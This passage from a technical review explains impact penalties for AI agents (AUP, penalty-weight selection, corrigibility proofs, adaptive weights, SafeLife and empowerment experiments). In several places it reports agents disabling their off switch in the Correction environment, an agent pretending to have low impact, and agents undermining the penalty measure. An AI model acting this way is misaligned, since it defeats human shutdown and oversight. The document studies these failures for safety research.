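Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting all changes can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable ones. If the vase is already broken and the robot mends it, the values of arranging flowers and selling the vase rise from 0 to 0.8 and 0.6, an average change of 0.35. Breaking it again would lower both values by the same amounts, so a two-sided penalty treats repair and destruction as equally large impacts, and only the main reward can favour repair.

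The penalty also discourages some kinds of help more than others. If the robot repairs a lift that it uses itself, it gains options along with everyone else and incurs a penalty. If it repairs a staircase that it cannot climb, its own options hardly change, so the penalty is almost zero. When a designer measures other people's options instead, there is much less reason to penalise gains, because giving people more power is usually the point of helping them.

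Turner expected AUP to penalise general self-improvement heavily and allow only the small, specific improvements that an agent's task requires. That would be reassuring if the agent had a wrong goal, but it would also prevent much of the good that an agent with a good goal could do.

A designer could compromise by counting gains at half the rate of losses. The master key's penalty would then be 0.1125, barely more than the long route's 0.1. The robot would do best by taking the long route only when λ was between 80 and 90. Below 80 it would do better with the key, and above 90 it would do better by waiting. Counting gains in full widens that range to between 8 and 90.

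### Penalizing an agent for getting better at its own goal

A very capable agent might greatly increase its power without changing the attainable values of the chosen auxiliary goals, for example by building a helper machine that hides the gain. Turner later proposed replacing those goals with the agent's own main goal, because the agent cannot get better at its main goal without increasing that goal's attainable value.

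He then made three further changes. The penalty ignores the immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward now without penalty as long as its future prospects do not improve. It also ignores losses, because cautious plans often leave an agent less able to achieve its goal than the best plan would. Finally, he divided the gain by the cost of wasting a step, because even large changes in a very capable agent's situation may barely affect what it can achieve. The result is

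penalty = λ × max(V\*(after the action) − V\*(after the no-op), 0) ÷ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

where all the values refer to the main reward, averaged over possible next states if chance plays a part.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step by delivering parcels, and γ is 0.9. Its deliveries are then worth 10 in total. If it spends one step fetching a master key, it can earn 1.2 per step afterwards. That is worth 12 once it has the key and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 beforehand, so without a penalty it fetches the key. A no-op leaves the attainable value at 10.8 and wastes 10.8 − 0.9 × 10.8 = 1.08. The penalty for fetching the key is

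λ × (12 − 10.8) ÷ 1.08 = 1.11λ

while making a delivery has no penalty. The robot does without the key once λ exceeds 0.72.

Turner tested the new penalty in the Correction environment. The agent disabled the switch only at penalty weights up to 0.125, whereas with the earlier model-free version of AUP it had done so at weights up to 1. He considered it an open question whether the penalty would produce suitably mild behaviour in richer environments.

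He also identified several problems. Ignoring the immediate reward is safe only if an agent maximizing its reward for a single step can do no serious harm. The agent also has an incentive to avoid fluctuations in its prospects and to commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as possible. Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent could undermine the measure by restricting its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, and did not know whether any design would remove the incentive to do so.

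Readers raised the more basic objection that the variant no longer protects against ordinary side effects. Breaking the vase does not make the delivery robot any better at delivering parcels, so the short route is penalised no more than the long one and still earns 10 instead of 9. The robot therefore breaks the vase at any penalty weight. This version of AUP might restrain an agent that seeks power, but a designer would need another way to prevent damage like the broken vase.

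### AUP as one of five safeguards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, protects the off switch separately and uses AUP for other kinds of impact. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction. It shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor provokes its own shutdown, ensures that any agents it creates behave the same way, and otherwise pursues its task. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, from the highest weight to the lowest:

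- deference, for waiting until a human approves an action
- switch access, for keeping the off switch working
- truthfulness
- low impact
- the task reward

The impact score extends AUP to agents that cannot observe everything:

impact = average over auxiliary utilities u of |expected u before − expected u after|

The measure counts both gains and losses, and its expectations come from the agent's beliefs about the state. Each function u scores the state from 0 to 1, for example by whether the off switch works. A designer could use an attainable value as the score, but the proofs do not require it. The no-op is defined to leave the world unchanged, so the measure would also count changes that other people make during the step, much as a starting-state baseline does.

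The main proof covers one round of a game. The agent can act without permission (which disables its off switch), propose an action and wait for a reply, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either approves the action or shuts the agent down. Nayebi proves that, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal policy waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, has zero measured impact and pursues the task only within those limits.

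The required gaps depend on the range of the task reward and the smallest impact that the measure can register. Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1, and the smallest nonzero impact is 0.1. The impact weight must then exceed 20. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. With an impact weight of 21, the smallest impact is penalised by 2.1, while the task reward can improve by at most 2, so no task is worth any measurable impact.

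This is close to the strict prohibition that ruled out making the omelette. The proof avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent always has a truthful message with zero impact. Since the agent always waits, the proof uses the impact score to choose between messages, not between routes past a vase.

Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the agent learns the scores imperfectly. With the weights above, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact is at most about 11 times the total error. The total error is the shortfall in the agent's planning plus four times the largest error in its overall score. A total error of 0.01 gives a bound of 11%, and one of 0.1 gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Larger gaps tighten the bound, but larger weights also magnify errors in the scores. The error must also be small in every possible situation,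 not just on average.

Extending the result to many rounds requires stronger assumptions. Any agents that the first one creates must inherit its five scores, and each safety margin must outweigh everything that could follow in later rounds. Larger weights can achieve this only if γ is below ½, and in the example γ would have to be below about 0.05. For more patient agents, such as those in Correction, which had a γ of 0.996, the designer has to cap the rewards. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.5, ten rounds multiply the bound by 1,023.

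None of this ensures that a corrigible agent is useful. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average and that the human always shuts the agent down when the proposed action looks worse than shutdown. In his counterexample, the human approves everything. If acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, the agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and acts, although shutting down would do less harm.

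## How heavily to weigh the penalty

The delivery robot's penalties, averaged over its four auxiliary goals, are 0.5 for the short route, 0.1 for the long route and 0 for waiting. With a penalty weight of λ, the total rewards are

short route: 10 − 0.5λ

long route: 9 − 0.1λ

waiting: 0

The short route has an extra reward of 1 and an extra penalty of 0.4λ, so the long route becomes better once λ exceeds 2.5. The long route becomes worse than waiting once 0.1λ exceeds 9, or λ exceeds 90. Only a weight between 2.5 and 90 makes the robot deliver the parcel without breaking the vase.

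| λ | Short route | Long route | Waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 0 | Short route |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 | Long route |
| 50 | −15 | 4 | 0 | Long route |
| 100 | −40 | −1 | 0 | Waiting |

Both limits are ratios of reward to penalty:

lower limit = extra reward for the harmful route ÷ its extra penalty

upper limit = reward for the careful route ÷ its penalty

The upper limit is 36 times the lower one, which leaves plenty of room for error. With a worse list of goals, containing only sweeping and returning the parcel, the penalties would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the usable range would narrow to between 10 and 45. The original range would also narrow, to between 8 and 90, if the robot could take the master key and the penalty counted gains.

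The usable range of weights depends on the scale of the main reward. If the designer multiplied every reward by 10, the range would run from 25 to 900. Turner and colleagues prove in general that multiplying the main reward and λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

### When no weight works

Suppose the detour is so long that taking it earns only 1.5. The detour then beats the short route only at weights above 8.5 ÷ 0.4 = 21.25, and beats waiting only at weights below 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the robot breaks the vase at any weight below 20 and waits at any weight above it.

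A usable range of weights exists only if the careful route earns more reward per unit of penalty than the harmful one. In the original example, the careful route earns 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 and the harmful one earns 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. With the very long detour, the careful route earns 15 and the harmful one still earns 20, so there is no usable range.

Even when every task has a usable range of weights, the ranges may not overlap. Suppose the robot sometimes carries urgent medicine, which earns 100 by the short route and 60 by the long one, with the same penalties as before. The usable range for medicine runs from 100 to 600, but ordinary parcels need a weight below 90. If a designer sets one weight for both, the robot will either break vases on urgent deliveries or make no ordinary deliveries.

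A fixed limit on impact would avoid this conflict. If the robot had to choose the highest reward among actions with an impact of at most 0.3, it would take the long route with either kind of parcel. But differences in impact within the limit would not affect its choice, so it would prefer a route with a reward of 9.01 and an impact of 0.3 to one with a reward of 9 and an impact of 0.1.

*Low impact agency* treats the choice of weight as an open problem, even for a designer who has a correct measure of impact. It compares the trade-off to the one between risk and return, and suggests ruling out any action that is not on the "efficient frontier", meaning that another action offers more value for the same impact or less. This would rule out a route that earned 8 with a penalty of 0.3, because the long route earns more and has a smaller penalty. The short route would remain because it earns the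 most, so the designer would still need a weight to choose between it and the long route.

### Searching with a hidden score

Researchers usually find a weight by trial, as Krakovna and colleagues did in Sushi, Vase and Box. Turner and colleagues varied the weight, λ, in their five test worlds and gave each run a score that was hidden from the agent. A run gained 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, so an agent that did both scored −1, worse than if it had done nothing. In a world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, it did so when the weight was small.

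A designer who knows enough to write such a score could put the −2 directly into the reward. The search can therefore show whether any weight works, but it can't be used to choose one where the harm is unknown. A designer might tune λ in a model office full of known breakables and then use the same weight in a real building, but that would work only if rewards and impacts were in roughly the same proportion in both places. The urgent medicine example shows how easily that proportion can differ.

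### Choosing a unit for impact

The size of a penalty depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as whether the designer scores the auxiliary goals from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Turner and colleagues remove the effect of this choice by dividing the total change in attainable value by the total that would be attainable after doing nothing:

scaled impact = sum of changes ÷ sum of attainable values after the no-op

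For the delivery robot, the attainable values after waiting add up to 2.9. The short route changes them by 2.0 in total and the long route by 0.4. Dividing these changes by 2.9 gives scaled impacts of about 0.69 and 0.14. The usable range becomes roughly 1.8 to 65. Its upper limit is still 36 times the lower one, because dividing every penalty by the same number changes both limits by the same factor.

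The division corrects for the scale of the whole set of goals, but not for a single goal scored on a different scale from the rest. If the designer scored the sale of the vase in pounds, with a value of 60 instead of 0.6, that one goal would make up nearly all of both sums. The short route's scaled impact would rise to 0.99, and the shards on the floor would contribute very little to it.

An advantage of this unit is that, for actions that destroy options, an impact of 1 always means the impact of reducing every attainable value to zero. Reaching the goal square had this impact in most of the test worlds, because it ended the episode and the agent could achieve nothing more. Reaching the goal therefore yielded a reward of 1 − λ, and no agent with a weight above 1 ever finished its task that way. This makes the earlier off-switch result less impressive, because the version of AUP that learned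 without a model left the switch alone only at weights above 1, where it had nothing to gain by staying on.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proposed measuring impact in units of a small reference act. The designer gives the agent a device that makes one paperclip, and the agent estimates how much using it would change its attainable values. Its total is then

utility − impact ÷ (N × impact of one paperclip)

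where utility lies between 0 and 1, and N is an "impact budget". The agent therefore never chooses a plan whose expected impact exceeds that of N paperclips.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference act is printing a label, with an impact of 0.001. The long route then has the same impact as printing 100 labels, and the short route the same as printing 500. With the main rewards rescaled to 0.9 and 1, the robot delivers carefully if N is between about 111 and 4,000. These are the old limits of 90 and 2.5 in another unit, but the designer can now think about them in terms of a familiar act.

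The reference act could have an unusually large impact, which would make the budget too high. Turner's remedy was to try about 50 similar acts and use the smallest impact above zero, including those from earlier steps, as the unit. The agent also receives a prohibitive penalty for any action it expects to raise the unit. If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op receives a prohibitive penalty, so the agent stops and the designer can take it offline.

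### Starting strict and relaxing

These units don't determine how large the budget should be. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something effective. This has a great advantage over a hidden score, because the designer only has to recognize success at the task. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a λ of 200 and its designer halves it after each failure to deliver. The robot waits at 200 and at 100. At 50 it takes the long route and delivers the parcel, so the designer stops without having had to think about the vase.

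The method can still fail in two ways. If the usable range were narrow, say from 60 to 90, halving the weight from 100 to 50 would skip the range, and the agent would break the vase on its first delivery. Smaller steps would prevent this. But if there is no usable range, as with the very long detour, the agent takes the short route on its first delivery however small the steps are.

In Turner's 2018 version, the designer starts with a small budget N and raises it. An agent with a wrong goal and a large budget might pretend to have a low impact. Turner argued that the same agent with a small budget would not cooperate with versions of itself with larger budgets, so it would pursue its goal as well as the small budget allowed. He acknowledged that nobody knows what a larger budget will permit before trying it, so the designer should stop as soon as the agent is useful. Abram Demski, who commented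 on a draft, objected that the scheme invites abuse by greedy people. For example, a designer whose robot delivers ten parcels a day will be tempted to see whether a slightly larger budget would give twelve. Turner agreed, but saw no way to find the smallest workable budget automatically without building human values into the method.

### Four numbers that give a safe weight

Turner later worked out how much a designer would have to know to choose a suitable weight at the first attempt. He assumed a measure of impact that ranks catastrophes well above reasonable plans, and utilities between 0 and 1. The designer then needs four numbers:

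- the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan
- the largest impact of any reasonable plan worth considering
- the utility of the best reasonable plan
- the utility of the worst reasonable plan

Suppose a plan's score is its utility, which is at most 1, minus λ times its penalty, and that doing nothing scores 0. Suppose also that a catastrophic plan has a penalty of at least 10, that the best reasonable plan has a utility of at least 0.7 and a penalty of at most 1, and that a plan too poor to count as reasonable has a utility below 0.4. A catastrophic plan then scores at most 1 − 10λ, which is below 0 if λ is above 0.1. The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.7 − λ, so it beats any plan that is too poor if λ is at most 0.3. With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent therefore chooses a plan that is neither useless nor catastrophic.

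The upper limit is three times the lower one, so a designer who lowers the weight by less than a factor of three at each step cannot skip the safe range. The range is wider still, because a catastrophic plan has to score higher than the reasonable plans as well as doing nothing. Compared with even the worst reasonable plan, it gains at most 0.6 in utility and adds at least 9 units of impact, so it cannot be chosen until λ falls below 0.067. The upper limit is 4.5 times this new lower limit.

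The delivery robot example shows how cautious the method is. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and any harmless delivery worth at least 0.5 counts as reasonable. The best reasonable delivery is then the long route, worth 0.9. The simple version of the calculation gives a range from 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 to (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = 4. In the robot's original units, this is 20 to 40, well inside the true range of 2.5 to 90.

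The result requires an upper limit on utility, so a designer whose rewards have no such limit cannot use it. A reader of Turner's post preferred a fixed limit on impact to a penalty, because an AI might find a plan with an enormous impact and an even larger utility, such as taking over the universe. Turner replied that utilities in his setting could not exceed 1.

The ratio of 10 to 1 is also not enough on its own, because it guarantees a gap between the impacts of reasonable plans and catastrophes but doesn't determine where the gap begins. The designer still has to measure impact in a known unit, such as one paperclip. The hardest number to obtain is the smallest impact of any catastrophe, because the designer has to be sure that the measure gives a large value to every catastrophe, including those nobody has imagined. Turner accepted that the argument for this would remain informal. His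 result moves the uncertainty from how heavily to weigh the penalty to whether the measure captures every catastrophe, which is at least a clearer question.

### Adjusting the weight after each action

Overman and Bayati (2026) avoid choosing a weight in advance by changing it while the agent works. After each action, the agent learns its loss, a number from 0 for no violation to 1 for a full one. The designer sets a target for the average loss and a step size, and the weight changes by the rule

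new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target)

With a step size of 0.1 and a target violation rate of 10%, the weight λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after an action without one. The increase from one violation cancels the decrease from nine other actions, so λ stays level only when 10% of actions are violations.

Suppose the delivery robot passes a new vase on every trip and starts with a λ of 0. It breaks the first 28 vases, which raises λ to 2.52, and then takes the long route for the first time. A few trips by the long route bring λ back below 2.5, and the robot breaks another vase. From then on it breaks about one vase in ten. If λ started at 50, the robot would take the long route about 4,750 times and then settle into the same pattern.

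A designer who relaxes a strict weight by hand stops at the first weight that produces a delivery, while this rule keeps lowering the weight until a violation occurs. Unless the designer sets a floor at zero, a long run without violations can also push λ negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for impact.

In return, the rule comes with a guarantee. Let λ_max be a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action, such as waiting. After n actions,

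average loss ≤ target + ((λ_max − starting λ) ÷ step size + 1) ÷ n

The proof uses λ to keep a running total of excess loss. Every loss above the target raises λ, so the total excess equals the rise in λ divided by the step size. But λ cannot rise more than one step above λ_max, because above λ_max the agent chooses only the baseline, which causes no loss and lowers λ again. The total excess is therefore bounded, and the average excess shrinks as n grows.

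The ceiling can be high. For the delivery robot, λ_max is 90, so the extra term is 901 ÷ n. After 1,000 deliveries the bound is still above 100%, although the robot would have broken about 12.5% of the vases. After 100,000 deliveries the bound is 10.9%.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose to cause trouble. It requires a finite number of situations and actions, and a penalty above zero for every action except the baseline. The baseline must also be harmless, so the guarantee doesn't cover the car that crashes when the driver does nothing.

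Most importantly, the agent has to observe the loss. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay only adds a term that shrinks with time, and that random errors tend to average out, but systematic errors do not. If the owner noticed only half the broken vases, the rule would hold the observed rate at 10% while the true rate was about 20%. Someone must also define what counts as a violation, so the rule gives no protection against damage that nobody is looking for, which is the kind impact penalties were originally meant to prevent. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A robot that burned down one building in 10,000 deliveries would be far below its target.

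### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which a player often has to choose between success and ethical conduct. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action would be. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty was the total difference between an action's scores and those of the baseline, the available action with the fewest violations. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1.

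| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates are close to the targets largely because the rule changes λ until the observed rate fits. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess at the 5% target to the short runs. The rewards are more informative, because the rule doesn't determine them. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent lost no reward with a target of 15%, and Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play often went together with success there. In *Pendragon Rising*, the agent earned 21% less reward with the same target than it did without a penalty, and 27% less with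 a target of 5%.

Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, using the benchmark's categories. The results therefore show that the agent kept to a target when another copy of the same model did the counting. A human judge might have counted differently.

Overman and Bayati also used the rule on a coding agent that sometimes received adversarial instructions. The rule kept the rate of harmful changes near the chosen levels, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

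The penalty in the text games has the form of AUP, but it measures how differently the evaluators rate an action and the baseline, which need not reflect lost options. An action that closed off many possibilities would have a small penalty if the evaluators gave it scores similar to the baseline's. Because the penalty counts differences in both directions, an action they rated as much more honest than the baseline would have a large penalty. The results are good evidence that a designer can adjust a penalty weight automatically, but they provide little evidence about opportunity cost as a measure of impact.

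### Fixed and adjustable weights compared

One experiment in the appendix does use attainable values. Overman and Bayati built a 10-by-12 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without entering cells that contained animals. Eight species became common in summer and scarce in winter over a 50-step cycle, and avoiding harm to each species was a separate auxiliary goal. One agent used AUP with a fixed λ of 0.2, and the other adjusted λ toward a target of 22.5%.

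Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the two agents caused harm on almost the same share of steps, 22.5% with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the adjustable one. The agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward, 70 compared with 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

Shorter runs of 70 steps suggested why. In winter, the fixed agent once waited for 33 consecutive steps and visited only 19 cells, while the adjustable agent never waited for more than 12 and visited 36. The fixed agent harmed 88 animals in summer and 19 in winter, while the adjustable agent harmed 61 and 55. Over both runs, the adjustable agent therefore harmed slightly more animals, 116 compared with 107. The loss recorded only whether a step caused harm, not how many animals it affected, so nothing in the rule worked to reduce that number.

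Overman and Bayati designed this world to expose the weakness of a fixed weight, and it does so convincingly. It is a less suitable test of the guarantee, because staying put was the baseline, yet by their definition it counted as harm whenever animals appeared in the agent's own cell.

### Whether a low-impact agent would be useful

A penalty weight that makes an agent safe can also make it useless. A reply in the 2019 thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* quoted the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought it hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two goals, and thought that work on impact measures had not yet dealt with it.

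Another contributor explained how such a trade-off could arise. If the measure mostly registers things that people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules, it will be nearly the same for a harmful action as for a harmless one. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty also includes 1,000 auxiliary goals about air currents, each of which changes by 0.5 on either route. The average penalties become 0.5 for the short route and 0.498 for the long one. The long route now beats the short one only above a weight of about 628, but the robot stops delivering at 20, so any weight high enough to protect the vase also makes the robot useless.

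A further reply accepted that AUP might prevent catastrophes but doubted that it would prevent lesser damage. An AI that was safe only because of AUP would then be unsuitable for ordinary tasks, such as inventing a better product. People could justify using it only where the stakes were high enough to accept some damage, such as to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Turner was more hopeful about usefulness. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he pointed out that a budget limits impact, not achievement, so a more capable agent might make several times as many paperclips by using the same budget efficiently. The text games partly fit this view, since the restrained agent lost nothing in one of them at the loosest target. But the penalty in those games tracked ethical ratings, and an agent can often win a game honestly. There may be no equally good way to do some jobs, such as rebuilding a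 power grid, without large changes.

The overhead for developers is a separate obstacle. One of the doubts Turner listed when he opened the 2019 discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* was that competition encourages people to cut corners on safety, especially where it adds overhead. An impact penalty adds computing costs, implementation work and the time needed to relax the weight slowly. In the text games, five evaluators had to score about five possible actions at each step, or about 25 extra ratings per move. A developer might accept that for an agent that handles payments, but not for one that answers thousands of routine requests a minute.

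Turner also worried about what happens when several developers can build a powerful AI but none knows how to give it the right goals. Every developer would then have to keep the penalty strict, and the first to relax it too far or drop it could cause the catastrophe the others had avoided.

He quoted a more fundamental doubt from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected people to want AI for negotiating agreements, improving institutions and managing the effects of other AI systems in a rapidly changing world. It is unclear what low impact would mean for such work, or whether the terrible outcomes would involve a larger impact than the intended ones. Christiano thought low impact would matter most in a situation he considered quite unlikely, where people could build an AI that would transform the world, had all agreed not to, and were mainly afraid of doing so by accident.

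## Estimating lost options in large environments

The delivery robot has three actions and four auxiliary goals, so its designer can list every attainable value in a small table. A real agent can meet far more situations than any table could hold, so it has to estimate what it could still achieve in each one.

### The cost of exact calculation

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a number for every pair of states, measuring how easily the agent can get from one to the other. The room with ten breakable vases has 1,024 states and therefore about a million pairs. With thirty vases, there are about a billion states and 10^18 pairs, even if nothing else in the room changes.

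AUP needs only a short list of goals, but as Overman and Bayati point out, it requires an optimal Q-function for each one. With 30 vases and five actions, a tabular learner would need about five billion entries per goal. To fill the table, it would also have to try most of those state-action pairs, often several times. Each auxiliary goal is a separate reinforcement learning problem and may be as hard as the main task.

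Both measures also require predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. Rollouts require modeling everything that moves for many steps ahead. Q-values avoid part of this work because Q(s, ∅) already averages over whatever happens during one step of doing nothing, and an agent can learn it from experience without a model. However, the comparison then covers only one step of inaction, which is why the model-free version of AUP disabled its off switch.

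### AUP as a learning procedure

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the tables with neural networks, which can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from its resemblance to familiar ones. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one or more auxiliary reward functions.
2. For each one, train a network to estimate its Q-function, Qᵢ.
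3. Start training a new agent on the main task. Whenever it takes an action a in a state s, look up Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every auxiliary goal.
4. Subtract the penalty from the main reward: new reward = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.
5. Adjust the agent's policy to earn more of the new reward, and return to step 3.

The penalty weight starts very low and rises steadily during training. If it were high from the beginning, the agent would settle on doing nothing before it had learned the task.

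Turner and colleagues also proved that this penalty is small for actions the agent can easily reverse. Suppose auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can always get from either of two situations to the other within k steps. The attainable value of any goal then differs between them by at most

(1 − γ^k) ÷ (1 − γ)

The experiment used a γ of 0.97, which makes the limit 1 for a change that takes one step to reverse and about 4.7 for one that takes five. An irreversible change can alter an attainable value by up to 33. The proof applies to true attainable values, but the agent has only the networks' estimates.

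### The SafeLife game

The researchers tested the procedure on SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. These rules can turn a small disturbance into a large one, because each cell that dies affects its neighbours on the next step.

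SafeLife adds an agent that can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. The agent earns its main reward by building patterns in marked areas or by removing red cells. The levels also contain green cells, which don't affect this reward, so they have the same role as the vase. The agent can damage them just by walking past, because no cell next to the agent can come to life or die.

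The game computes a side-effect score that the agent does not see. The score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. It measures roughly how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. Leaving every green cell alone scores 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the small grid worlds of earlier AUP tests.

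### An auxiliary goal that nobody chose

The earlier tests gave each state a random score, but no agent could learn billions of unrelated scores, so Turner and colleagues generated an auxiliary reward from the game's images.

An agent first took 100,000 random steps and recorded images of the screen. The researchers then used these images to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other tries to reconstruct it. Here the compressed version was a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The researchers did not decide what the number should represent or label green cells as important. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-function for this reward, and the last 3.9 million training on the main task with the penalty.

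The researchers compared this agent with four others:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty
- DQN (deep Q-network), a neural-network form of Q-learning, also with no penalty
- an AUP agent whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image
- an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state

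All except DQN used PPO to learn. The table compares the autoencoder version of AUP with plain PPO and shows how the penalty on changed cells performed.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | Slightly above PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells, easy levels | About 75% | About the same as PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
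| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Below PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, but not always by the most. In the three tasks where nothing changed unless the agent changed it, the penalty on changed cells was close to the hidden score, so it protected the green cells well. In the fourth, new yellow cells kept appearing by themselves, which made the starting state a poor baseline, and the agent penalized for changed cells wandered erratically.

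AUP did worst on the levels with more green cells, where it earned less reward than either unpenalized agent. It took about 780 steps per episode there, compared with 472 for PPO. The random sum of pixels was a poor auxiliary reward in most tasks. It made no difference when the agent had to remove red cells, but in the fourth task it reduced side effects by 48% and the agent earned as much reward as the autoencoder version.

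The extra cost was modest. A run took 8 hours on a graphics processor with AUP and 6 with plain PPO.

### How much the SafeLife results show

The researchers tuned their settings only on the easy building levels, so the other three tasks are fairer tests. Even on the easy levels, the size of the benefit varied. In a separate set of runs with the same settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, a much smaller reduction than in the main comparison. The paper's appendix suggests that AUP is sensitive to which levels the game generates.

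Most agents also trained on only eight levels, and their final test used the same eight. Side effects generally increased with more levels, although every version of AUP still caused fewer than PPO. One version, which compressed each image to 16 numbers instead of one, did well even when each episode took place on a new level.

A single auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife and more than two worked poorly, whereas one of the small grid worlds had needed about five. The researchers again suspected that the values of different goals rise and fall together. This could explain why one goal was enough, but not why four were worse.

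It is also surprising that a single arbitrary goal works in a world this large, where random goals should give little protection. The discount factor may partly explain this. At 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 5% of its value, so the estimates depend mostly on what is nearby, including the cells the agent is about to disturb.

Turner and colleagues also wondered whether the penalty was guiding the agent toward better ways of doing the task, since the agent sometimes learned faster than PPO. They did not clearly understand what their auxiliary network had learned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learned penalty can protect something the reward does not cover, but weaker evidence that it did so by measuring lost options.

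### Later work on SafeLife

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained two agents. The first, a "safe agent", learned only to avoid side effects, using the game's side-effect signal as its reward. The second learned the task, with a penalty when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could restrain agents on other tasks without further training, and the results were competitive with subtracting the side-effect signal directly from each agent's reward.

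This approach is useful if a designer can measure the damage in one setting and wants to prevent it in others. But someone must first write the side-effect signal. AUP needed no such signal during training, so the two methods solve different problems.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit, promoted SafeLife as a public benchmark. Weights & Biases' *Getting Started with SafeLife* describes a fixed set of 100 puzzles for measuring the trade-off between performance and side effects.

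*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) found that more training did not reliably reduce side effects in agents without an impact penalty. It tested agents on 13,000 building levels, using a side-effect scale on which destroying every green cell scores 1. When DQN's training increased from 5 million to 30 million steps, its average reward rose from 27% to 50% of the maximum, while its side-effect score went from 0.23 to 0.25. PPO's side-effect score fell from 0.32 to 0.24 by 10 million steps and then stayed level. The least-trained DQN had the lowest side-effect score of any agent, but it passed only 4% of the levels.

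Experiments on SafeLife seem to have stopped around 2021. Turner included the AUP results in his 2022 thesis and then moved on to theory, using a game in which a person tells the AI its true objective only after it has acted for some time.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Lost options are also harder to estimate for an agent built on a language model, because it receives its situation as text. "The agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" describe the same state, but a program that counts states would treat them as different states. Overman and Bayati's penalty for text games avoided this problem by using other models' ratings of each action instead of estimating what the agent could still do.

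Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that does estimate something close to an agent's options. It measures "effective empowerment", which is how much an agent's actions reveal about where it will end up:

effective empowerment = average of log₂ (P(future state | present state, action) ÷ P(future state | present state))

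Suppose an agent stands before two doors that lead to different rooms and takes each door half the time. An observer who doesn't know the agent's action gives each room a probability of ½. Knowing the action raises the probability of the room the agent enters to 1, so the effective empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If both doors led to the same room, it would be 0. It would also be 0 if the agent always took the left door, even though the right one was open. Ordinary empowerment would still be 1 bit then, because it is calculated using the action probabilities that maximize it instead of the agent's actual ones.

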